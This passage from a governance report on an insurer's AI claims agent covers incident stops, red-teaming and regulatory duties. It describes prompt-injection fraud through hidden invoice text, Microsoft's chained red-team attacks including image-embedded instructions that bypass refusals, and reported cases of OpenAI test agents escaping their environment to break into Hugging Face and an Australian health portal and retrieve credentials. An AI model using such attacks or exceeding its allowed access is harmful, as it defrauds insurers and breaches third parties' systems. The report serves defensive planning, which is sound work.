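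The fast tiers can still work if the authority column names the person who is accountable for the stop, not the person who carries it out. The CISO can decide in advance, in writing, which events will stop the agent. Software can then act within seconds, while the CISO remains accountable for the rule. Executive judgment is more useful at the restart, when there is time for it.

Like the payment cap, automatic stops let an attacker cause delays on purpose, and a rush of claims after a hailstorm might trigger one by accident. So the insurer should choose the mildest response that contains the loss. Often it can hold payments while the agent continues to read emails and fill in forms.

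A person is often quick enough to handle slower alarms. At 2,000 emails a day, the agent receives about 83 an hour, or one every 43 seconds. If the operator halts it within five minutes, about seven emails are exposed, which could cost at most $3,500. To act that quickly, the operator must be able to halt the agent without asking anyone. A mistaken halt of half an hour delays about 42 emails, so the insurer can tolerate some false alarms and shouldn't punish operators for them.

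OpenAI has adopted a slower rule since the Hugging Face incident. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the teams paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the work. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which would probably have changed the decision of June 27. But 30 minutes is too long for the insurer, since an attack in which every email succeeded would reach the $20,000 daily cap in 29 minutes. The insurer's operator should stop the payments before investigating.

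OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. The insurer needs something similar for nights when the operator is dealing with another problem.

### An attack at two in the morning

Suppose fraudsters have taken out genuine policies with the insurer. Early on a Tuesday, they start sending invoices with hidden text that makes the model record excluded damage as covered. The insurer pays the claims into the accounts on file, which belong to the fraudsters.

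| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 2:00 | The first false payment goes out | Nobody has noticed |
| 2:07 | An alarm shows four payments of exactly $480 | Operator and security analyst |
| 2:10 | The agent loses its payment credentials | Operator, without asking |
| 2:30 | Copies of the emails, logs, system prompt and model version go into storage that the AI team cannot alter | Security analyst |
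| 3:00 | The CISO takes charge, asks the bank to recall the payments and calls the supplier | CISO |
| 8:00 | Staff begin on the overnight emails | Head of claims |
| 10:00 | The hidden text comes to light, and a search of older emails begins | Architect and security analysts |
| 12:00 | Affected customers receive a first message, and regulators receive any notice the law requires | Head of claims and compliance officer |
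| 16:00 | Testers repeat the attack against the proposed fix | Red team |
| Wed 10:00 | The agent may pay again | CISO, after the head of claims accepts the remaining risk |

About 14 emails reach the agent before the halt at 2:10, so the insurer can lose at most $7,000. In this case, six of the emails contain the hidden text, and the fraudsters receive $2,880. If the operator had to wait for an executive who arrived at 10:00, eight hours after the attack began, about 667 emails would reach the agent and the fraudsters could take the full $20,000.

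Stopping the agent leaves about 486 emails waiting by 8:00. At five minutes each, they would take five people a full day, and more keep arriving. The head of claims will want the agent back by lunchtime. A reasonable compromise is to let it fill in forms again on Tuesday while staff compare each form with the original invoice and approve every payment.

The responsibility matrix has no row for telling customers about an incident. The insurer should add one, with the head of claims accountable and the compliance officer consulted on legal duties. Honest customers need to know that their claims are late, and anyone whose details the agent revealed needs to know which details. If the analysts are still searching, the insurer can say so in its first message and give a date for the next one.

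Commercial AI models may refuse to help with the search of older emails. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that, after the break-in, such models refused to analyse its attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own computers. The company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no attack data left its systems. It advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. The insurer's analysts might need to search 60,000 emails from the past month, many of them containing customers' personal details.

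Restarting a system needs as much care as halting it. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8. The insurer should restart its system only when the architect can explain the cause and the red team has tried and failed to repeat the attack. The CISO signs off on the restart, as at the release gate. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause work, notify affected parties and approve a restart after such an incident.

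### Telling other organisations

The Fastly respondents disagreed over whether incident duties were clear within individual companies. When an incident involves two companies, each may hold part of the evidence without knowing that the rest exists.

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

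An alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, but at first nobody connected it to the incident at Hugging Face. The alarm led OpenAI's responders to find Hugging Face credentials the next day among files that the agents had saved, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its models were probably involved, and said so publicly on July 21. In a later update to that statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners.

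Hugging Face's early announcement helped because OpenAI already knew about a break-in that its own findings might explain. The damage was limited. Schneier (2026) reported in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to the hacking tests. He also asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company chose to run the test and was the only party that could stop it at the source.

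The review that followed uncovered an earlier breach in Australia. An experimental OpenAI agent, asked to research public spending on medicines, had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The portal held no individual medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct who knew what. The dates below are in Australian time.

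| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal, and nobody notices |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
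| September 14 | The agency's CISO warns its other technology executives |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
| September 24 | The government tells the public |

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed the breach. For at least 29, OpenAI knew but told nobody in the government, and for nine, Services Australia had the warning. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and for using a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

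OpenAI said it had spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a reasonable aim, because a vague warning can make another organisation search for a problem that does not exist. But the first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. In the September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said the model had retrieved some, in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

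The government's early account also needed correcting. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' visits to three other Australian sites appeared normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and that it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

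OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The following week, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform affected parties even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which Australia is considering.

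The insurer could send or receive such a warning. If the supplier found a weakness and emailed a warning to a mailbox that nobody read for 36 hours, the agent would process almost 3,000 more emails, and an attacker could reach the payment cap twice. The contract should therefore give the supplier a phone number that somebody answers at night. The CISO needs similar numbers for the supplier and the bank, and can check them by calling both during the monthly stop rehearsal.

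## Red teams: independence, method and getting findings fixed

The insurer's red team attacks the claims agent before its release, before each model update and after every serious fix. Most companies do no such testing. In IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, a survey of 113 CISOs, 66% had a dedicated AI policy but only 29% had tested their AI security at all. Even the 29% may overstate how much testing companies do, because the published figure does not separate a one-day exercise from a month of attacks.

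### From rules of engagement to retest

Before any attack, the testers and the host (the organisation whose system they will attack) agree on rules of engagement. Cybersecurity testers do this routinely, but AI red teams often lack such agreements, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). The paper assigns duties to both sides, and the last column applies them to the insurer.

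| Subject | Host's duty | Red team's duty | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define the goals, the main threats and the form of the results | Advise from experience, then keep to the agreement | A test mailbox and a copy of the payment system, with no real customers |
| Legal protection | Protect testers who act in good faith | Stay within the agreed limits | A signed letter from the CISO; the supplier's servers are off limits without its consent |
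| Disclosure | Set a policy, and allow publication after a grace period | Report weaknesses under that policy | Findings about the model also go to the supplier |
| Warning others | Decide who will do it, and keep the testers informed | Follow up if they hear nothing | The AI leader contacts the supplier |

A signed agreement does not restrain an AI agent that carries out the attacks. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, so testers who use AI agents should also cut the agents off from the internet and the live payment system.

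The team then writes its threat model, which names the attackers it will imitate, what they want and what they can already do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the possible harm and working backwards to how it could be caused. For the insurer, the main harms are false payments and leaked policy records. The testers might imitate a policyholder who pads an invoice, a fraud ring with genuine policies, or a former claims handler who remembers how the agent works. They should write their own threat model before they read the architect's, or they may miss the same threats.

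Testers need to check what the agent did, because its own reply is a poor guide to whether an attack worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no hint of it. In one successful attack, an email assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Software checked the agent's tool calls to establish what it had done. The insurer's testers should likewise look in the test payment system.

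A useful report explains how to repeat each attack, how often it worked, what harm it could do and who can fix it. Sinha and colleagues expect the testers to argue fairly for how serious a finding is and the host to work with them on a fix. Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, can't be fixed completely. The paper suggests treating these as a class and recording each way of exploiting them as a separate vulnerability. At the insurer, "the model can follow instructions in an invoice" would stay open indefinitely, while "text in an invoice can mark excluded damage as covered" would get an owner and a deadline.

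After the fix, the testers repeat the attack many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. An attack that used to work one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing a single retest even if the flaw is still there. The chance of such an attack failing every retest drops below 5% only after 29 retests. The testers should also reword the attack, since a fix may block only one phrase.

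### The model and the system around it

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) divide the work into two levels. Model-level testing looks for the model's limits and unexpected behaviour. System-level testing covers everything around the model, including people and procedures, over seven stages from the first idea to retirement. They think current practice concentrates far too much on the model. Their stages suggest questions like these for the claims agent.

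| Stage | What the testers might ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the claims department need an agent that pays, or only one that fills in forms? |
| Design | What happens if the policy lookup fails halfway through a claim? |
| Data | Could a past claimant have planted invented claims in the training data? |
| Development | Who can change the software libraries that open attachments? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, do claims go to staff or disappear? |
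| Maintenance | Would anyone notice the agent becoming slightly more generous each month? |
| Retirement | Who deletes the agent's credentials and the supplier's copies of claims? |

An insurer with 1,500 staff can't run seven full exercises for every AI system, but the first two stages take only an afternoon with the architect and a claims handler. Changes at those stages only require editing a document.

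Testers at each level should use the other's findings. If the model testers find that the model follows instructions written in white text on a white background, the system testers can check whether such text ever leads to a payment. If the system testers notice that staff approve the agent's referrals without reading them, the model testers can try attacks that would fool a hurried person.

### Microsoft's first 100 products

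Microsoft has published the fullest account of a central AI red team, in a paper that Mark Russinovich, deputy CISO for Azure, and Yonatan Zunger, deputy CISO for AI, helped write. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

Attackers seldom need advanced mathematics. Research papers often optimise an attack by computing how each change to the input affects the model's output, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that handwritten attacks often work just as well. One image-reading model usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same instructions appeared on top of a picture. The insurer's agent reads invoices, so its testers should try instructions in images as well as in text.

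The team also got further by combining weaknesses. In one operation, it used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another product, the flaw was in an outdated video-processing component, not the model, and a crafted file could exploit it to reach internal systems. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

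As the number of products grew, manual testing became impractical, so Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool that generates and scores attacks automatically. Running an attack many times also shows how likely it is to succeed. The paper still recommends that people choose the targets, invent new attacks and assess results in specialist fields, where language models are unreliable judges. It distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of known harms and cannot reveal new ones. Harmful content was harder to assess than security flaws, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

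The last lesson is that the work never ends. Microsoft recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it used on its Phi-3 models, to make attacks more expensive. This is one company's account of its own work, and it does not include the number of findings the product teams fixed.

Large developers have since pooled some of their testing. Staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes worked on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so a fraudster could develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Newer models have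 replaced most of those tested, so the organisers plan to repeat the competition every quarter.

### Where the team sits and who is on it

Nobody seems to have compared red-team placements directly, so the choice rests mostly on incentives and on what the testers need to know.

| Placement | Independence | Knowledge of the system | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the CISO | Independent of the AI team, but not of the CISO | Good on networks, weaker on models | Goes easy on the CISO's own monitoring |
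| Inside the AI organisation | Weak, because the AI leader wants the launch | Best | Shares the engineers' assumptions |
| Central team for all products | Independent of each product | Broad, but shallow at first | Products wait in a queue |
| Outside contractors | Strong, though they want to be hired again | Weakest at first | Leave before anyone fixes the findings |

A company can combine these placements. Microsoft has a central team, and its red teams report to the CISO. The central team only identifies risks, and the product teams get the resources to fix them. The testers then don't have to defend their own repairs, but this works only if the product teams have those resources.

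A red team most needs knowledge of the system when looking for problems and independence when deciding which findings are serious. The insurer can therefore let an AI engineer explain the agent to the testers without letting the AI leader edit their report. The red team works for the CISO, as in the responsibility matrix, but the head of claims should receive the same report on the same day, so that the CISO has less room to play down a finding about the security analysts.

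The insurer is probably too small for a permanent team. It could hire contractors once a year and before major changes, and have one of the CISO's analysts repeat their attacks in between. Contractors may also have better tools. Commercial models may refuse security work, as Hugging Face found. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic offers vetted testers models with fewer safeguards, but that only organisations can apply for the tier that covers red-teaming. A freelancer would not qualify. Some AI developers give outside evaluators a desk inside the company, which would be excessive for one claims agent.

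The team also needs both cybersecurity and AI skills. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cybersecurity red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding systems or exploiting ordinary software flaws. Practitioners may do more than they publish, as Microsoft's attack on the video component suggests. Still, an insurer that hired only one kind of specialist could miss flaws that the other kind would find.

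Some researchers would keep the two fields apart because they think AI systems are so different from other software that the habits of cybersecurity would hold back a young field. They want separate reporting centres and rewards for AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through a model or a database. Their reply is convincing for testing a single system, since a fraudster who can't fool the claims agent may try to steal its password.

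A good team for the insurer would have a security tester, a machine-learning engineer from outside the project, and a claims handler who knows what a plausible invoice looks like and how much claimants usually exaggerate.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the team sends 300 hostile emails to the claims agent and none produces a payment. An agent that sometimes fails could also get this result, though the CISO may want to sign the release gate because the agent resisted every email.

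If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1% and smaller when *p* is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. When every attack fails, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick estimate of this bound.

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 emails that arrive each day are hostile, or 1,200 in a 30-day month. If 1% of those succeeded, the insurer would lose $500 on each of 12 emails, or $6,000 in total.

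| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on success rate | Successes a month | Loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 114 | $57,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 12 | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 | $600 |

These are the highest rates that the tests cannot comfortably rule out, and the true rate may be much lower. A team that tried 30 attacks and a team that tried 3,000 could both report that every attack failed, so the report must state how many attacks the team tried.

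If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 19 successes a month. After fixing that weakness, the engineers should not report 299 failures out of 299, because the success suggests there are similar attacks that nobody tried. The repaired agent needs a fresh set of tests.

Even with a fresh set of test attacks, the calculation underestimates the loss because it treats hostile emails as random draws from the same pool as the tests. Fraudsters see which claims the insurer pays, drop what failed and repeat what worked. At a 1% success rate, 40 emails a day have a 33% chance of at least one success on the first day and a 94% chance within a week. If the fraudster then copies the successful email and every copy works, 40 emails a day cost the insurer $20,000 a day, which is the payment system's daily cap and more than three times the monthly loss in the calculation.

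Competition results support this worry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. For a selected set of these attacks, the success rate approached 100% against most models within ten tries. Attacks hidden in material the model was processing, like the text in the insurer's invoices, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model.

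In the later competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. The most resistant model had a 0.5% success rate, so a team that made 300 such attempts on it would have had a 22% chance of no successes. However, the competitors could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on how easily a single attack succeeds, not as an estimate of real-world success. The insurer's fraudsters would have less information, although they would have months to experiment.

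The team should spend part of its time running a fixed set of attacks, which produces a number that the insurer can compare across model versions. The testers should spend the rest pursuing near misses as a fraudster would, changing one detail after another. This second kind of testing isn't covered by the 1% bound, but it is more likely to find the email that succeeds every time. The CISO's sign-off should record the number of attacks, the model version and the daily cap.

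### When findings outrun fixes

Red-teaming often comes too late. Majumdar and colleagues object that many AI companies use it to test something they have already built, though its original purpose was to challenge a plan. If the insurer's testers discover a week before launch that the agent can look up any customer's policy, the architect may have to redesign the lookups. The head of claims, who has already announced the date, will be tempted to accept the risk. A session with the testers at the design stage would avoid much of this.

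Findings can also pile up because nobody has the time or the duty to fix them. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI models found in open-source software shows this on a large scale. Most of the flaws have nothing to do with AI systems, but the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, are in the same position as a product team that receives a red team's report.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. On November 2, Anthropic's ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Over roughly the previous two months, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries, and the number of fixes had risen by 15.

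The ledger undercounts the fixes. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying, but it still counts only 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and patches take time. Checking findings by hand also slows Anthropic down, and it has confirmed more flaws than it has had the capacity to report. Outside firms checked 1,862 of the reported flaws before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. The other 3,225 had no independent check, so some of them may be false alarms.

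Poor reports add to the backlog. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described real but minor ones. A red team would waste the architect's time in the same way if it sent every suspicious result from an automated tool.

Companies that own the software seem to fix it faster. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported in May 2026 that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. The comparison is rough, since Mozilla chose to take part and could plan for the work, but it suggests that a finding needs an owner with time to deal with it.

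At the insurer, the owner should be the person the responsibility matrix lists as accountable for the faulty part. The AI leader would own a fault in the agent's permissions, and the head of claims would own a payment limit that is too high. If the fault is in the supplier's model, the AI leader should press the supplier for a fix and add a safeguard in the meantime.

Deadlines for fixing software flaws before they are published are getting shorter. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw, down from 90, and 45 days for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic reasons that if one AI model can find a flaw, another probably will too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and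 to 30 in January 2028. It does not vary its deadlines by severity because it sees no link between how serious a flaw is and how likely attackers are to find it.

The insurer could use similar periods for its live agent, but it should contain a serious flaw much sooner.

| Finding | First response | Deadline for the fix | If the owner misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious: causes payments or reveals customers' data | Same day: staff approve payments, or lookups stop | 30 days | The restriction stays, and the chief operating officer decides what happens next |
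| Moderate: helps an attacker but needs another weakness | Within a week: the owner proposes a fix | 45 days | The CISO treats it as serious |
| Minor | The owner records it | Next planned release | The owner explains the delay in writing |

Only the red team should be able to close a finding, and only after repeating the attack and trying variations. Owners who close their own findings have a reason to test gently. If the head of claims formally accepts a risk, the finding should stay on the list, marked as accepted, with the date the acceptance expires.

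The insurer also needs to limit its backlog of unfixed findings. Once five serious findings are open, for example, the testers could stop looking for new ones and help with the repairs, because a sixth finding adds little protection if nobody can work on it.

### Testing for show

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found little agreement in the AI industry on what red-teaming meant. They accepted that companies might do useful work privately, but wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" if the organisation doesn't track the findings, fix the important ones and check the fixes.

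Pressure inside companies can push testing in this direction. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. They concluded that organisational resistance and inertia weakened red-teaming. The paper also draws on a general theory of organisations that people tend to concentrate on following the procedure when they can't easily measure whether work achieves its aim. Red-teaming is vulnerable to this because a careful test that finds nothing looks much like a careless one. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common the problem is, especially outside China.

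Defenders of red-teaming mostly accept the criticism and offer better methods. Feffer and Sinha proposed a list of questions to guide future exercises, and both later contributed to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which includes written duties for hosts and testers. Microsoft's paper acknowledges the scepticism and responds with cases, including one in which a product team fixed the video component. That fix shows that red-teaming can be useful, but a single case can't show that it usually is.

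The criticism applies most clearly to a company that says only that it has red-teamed a product. The insurer's board can also ask how many attacks the testers made, what they were forbidden to touch, and what changed as a result. If several tests in a row lead to no changes, the board should question the tests' scope or the testers, because an agent that reads strangers' emails is unlikely to be so secure that it needs no fixes.

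## Compliance staff and auditors: what they check and what they cannot

Compliance staff and auditors check things like whether the insurer's operators read the alarms in February and whether anyone removed old permissions in June, mostly by asking for evidence. The board cannot learn this from the red team's report, which shows only which attacks worked on the days of the test.

### The three lines at the insurer

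| Line | Who | What they check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Head of claims, AI leader, architect, operators | The daily sample of payments, the agent's permissions, the tests before each release | Faults they built in or have got used to |
| Second | Compliance officer, the CISO's policy staff | Whether the rules fit the law and the agent, whether each check happened on time, whether accepted risks have expired | Whatever the first line leaves out of its reports |
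| Third | Internal auditor | Whether the first two lines do their jobs, using records that the auditor collects | Anything that changed after the audit |

Internal auditors usually assess the technical testing rather than repeat it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers models at banks, other staff check that models perform as expected (validation), and internal audit generally judges whether that work is rigorous and effective. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) reads this as a move towards asking whether the validators have the expertise, independence and standing to force a fix.

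The insurer's auditor would therefore ask who chose the attacks, whether anyone softened a finding between the draft and the final report, and whether the red team itself closed each finding. The auditor would not send the agent another 300 hostile emails. But an auditor who reads only documents is easy to mislead, so a few quick tests are worth repeating, such as requesting a $501 payment in the test copy of the payment system, which takes a minute.

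None of the three lines can certify that the agent will resist an attack that no one has thought of. The supplier holds the model weights, so the auditor has to rely on the supplier's certificates and test reports unless the contract allows more.

### When the CISO certifies the CISO's own controls

Because the CISO's office does both first-line and second-line work, it sometimes has to assess its own work. In the insurer's matrix, the CISO is accountable for monitoring the agent and also signs off on the release gate, which requires complete logs.

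Suppose the analysts set an alarm to ignore payments below $490 because it went off too often, and a fraudster starts claiming $480 at a time. If the board asks the CISO whether monitoring works, a truthful answer means admitting a mistake by the CISO's own team. A CISO who doesn't know about the setting will say in good faith that monitoring works.

The Federal Reserve guidance warns banks about this kind of conflict, such as misaligned incentives between the group that develops a model and the group that validates it. It doesn't insist on separate departments, because it places more weight on the rigour of a review than on the organisation chart. It calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get things changed. At the insurer, the compliance officer is independent of the CISO but may not understand an alarm rule, while a security analyst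 who would understand it depends on the CISO for promotion.

The CISO can run the controls and report on them if the board treats that report as management's own opinion and the internal auditor tests the monitoring once a year with a hired specialist. The specialist should not come from the firm that does the CISO's red-teaming. The compliance officer has a similar but smaller conflict of interest, because the matrix makes that officer accountable for keeping the evidence. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the evidence is any good.

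### What the general rules ask about roles

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to manage its AI. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and tell people about them. The only duties it specifies are making sure the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on how it performs. It doesn't mention a CISO or require one accountable person for each AI system. The insurer's matrix would satisfy the clause, and so might a much vaguer one. A certificate shows that an outside body found a functioning management system, which is useful when choosing a supplier, but it doesn't show that a particular agent resists prompt injection.

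The EU AI Act assigns duties to companies, mainly those that develop AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The deployer of such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must retain the system logs it controls for at least six months.

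Those high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reported. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the deadlines for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, in 2028. The Act's transparency duties kept their original date, August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

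If the insurer sells policies in the EU, it is probably both provider and deployer of the claims agent, because it built the agent around a rented model and runs it under its own name. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that settles household claims. The insurer's main duty under the Act today is therefore to make sure customers who deal with the agent know it is an AI system. The compliance officer should record why the agent is not high-risk and review that decision if the agent's duties change. If the Act's extra rules for developers of the most capable models applied, they would apply to the model's supplier.

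### What bank regulators expect

Bank regulators have long experience of checking models, and although the insurer is not a bank, its claims agent has much in common with a bank's payment agent. The current US guidance is SR 26-2, issued on April 17, 2026. It replaced SR 11-7 of 2011, so a checklist that still cites SR 11-7 is out of date.

The new version would not cover the claims agent even at a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explained in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance is also unenforceable and meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. American Banker observed that bankers would have to work out many questions about agents for themselves.

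On November 4, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The title follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

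The OCC's framework ranks AI systems by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced they are. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the OCC's example that a simple agent allowed to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers, the most critical of which is for systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or money. An agent that pays claims unsupervised would belong in that tier.

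The OCC also wants human oversight to be effective. According to Greenberg Traurig, reviewers may need the information, time and authority to reject an action, and approving large numbers of actions can undermine the oversight. This is a problem for the chief operating officer's compromise, in which staff approve each payment. At one approval a minute, a claims handler would make 480 decisions in an eight-hour day. The auditor could put ten false claims into the queue and count how many the handlers reject.

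US regulators have begun asking whether banks can track and audit the decisions of their AI agents, and how they would shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### NIST's profile and the argument over roles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, went through the list and added advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

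The December 2025 draft has little on roles. It recommends making a human responsible for an AI system's actions, and giving the staff who manage AI enough authority and budget. Each organisation decides who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. For securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues proposed a priority of 3 for that decision, lower than the priority of 1 they proposed for more frequent policy updates. That order seems wrong for the insurer, since an updated policy does little if nobody is accountable for following it.

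NIST received more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in May, commenters asked for entries on AI-specific roles and for recognition that developers, deployers and others have different responsibilities. NIST proposed two options. One was a shared responsibility matrix near the start of the document. The other, which it preferred, would attach roles to each outcome:

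- AI developers, who build, train and test models.
- AI deployers, who put systems into use and check that they comply with regulations.
- AI governance, meaning the managers and board members with legal authority over the organisation.
- End users.

Companies could then build their own responsibility matrix and show auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity", in NIST's words. NIST conceded that this might add needless complexity, because real jobs vary so much, and might make the profile look more rigid than intended. The list of four roles also groups operators and evaluators together as deployers, though the three lines would separate them, and it includes no auditor. An insurer that adopted these roles could have the same team run the agent and evaluate it.

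Participants at the January workshop also asked for guidelines that were not too specific, because fast-changing technology would make them outdated. NIST reported that questions about accountability remained open. It has since renamed the project, and in mid-November 2026 the page for its *Cyber SI Profile* still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the voluntary profile as a benchmark. The insurer can use the draft to look for gaps, but it would be premature to reorganise its matrix around roles that NIST may still change.

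### One permission, from policy to audit finding

The insurer's policy allows an agent to hold only the permissions it needs for its approved purpose. After each quarterly review, the operator and the architect sign a form, and the compliance officer checks that it arrives on time.

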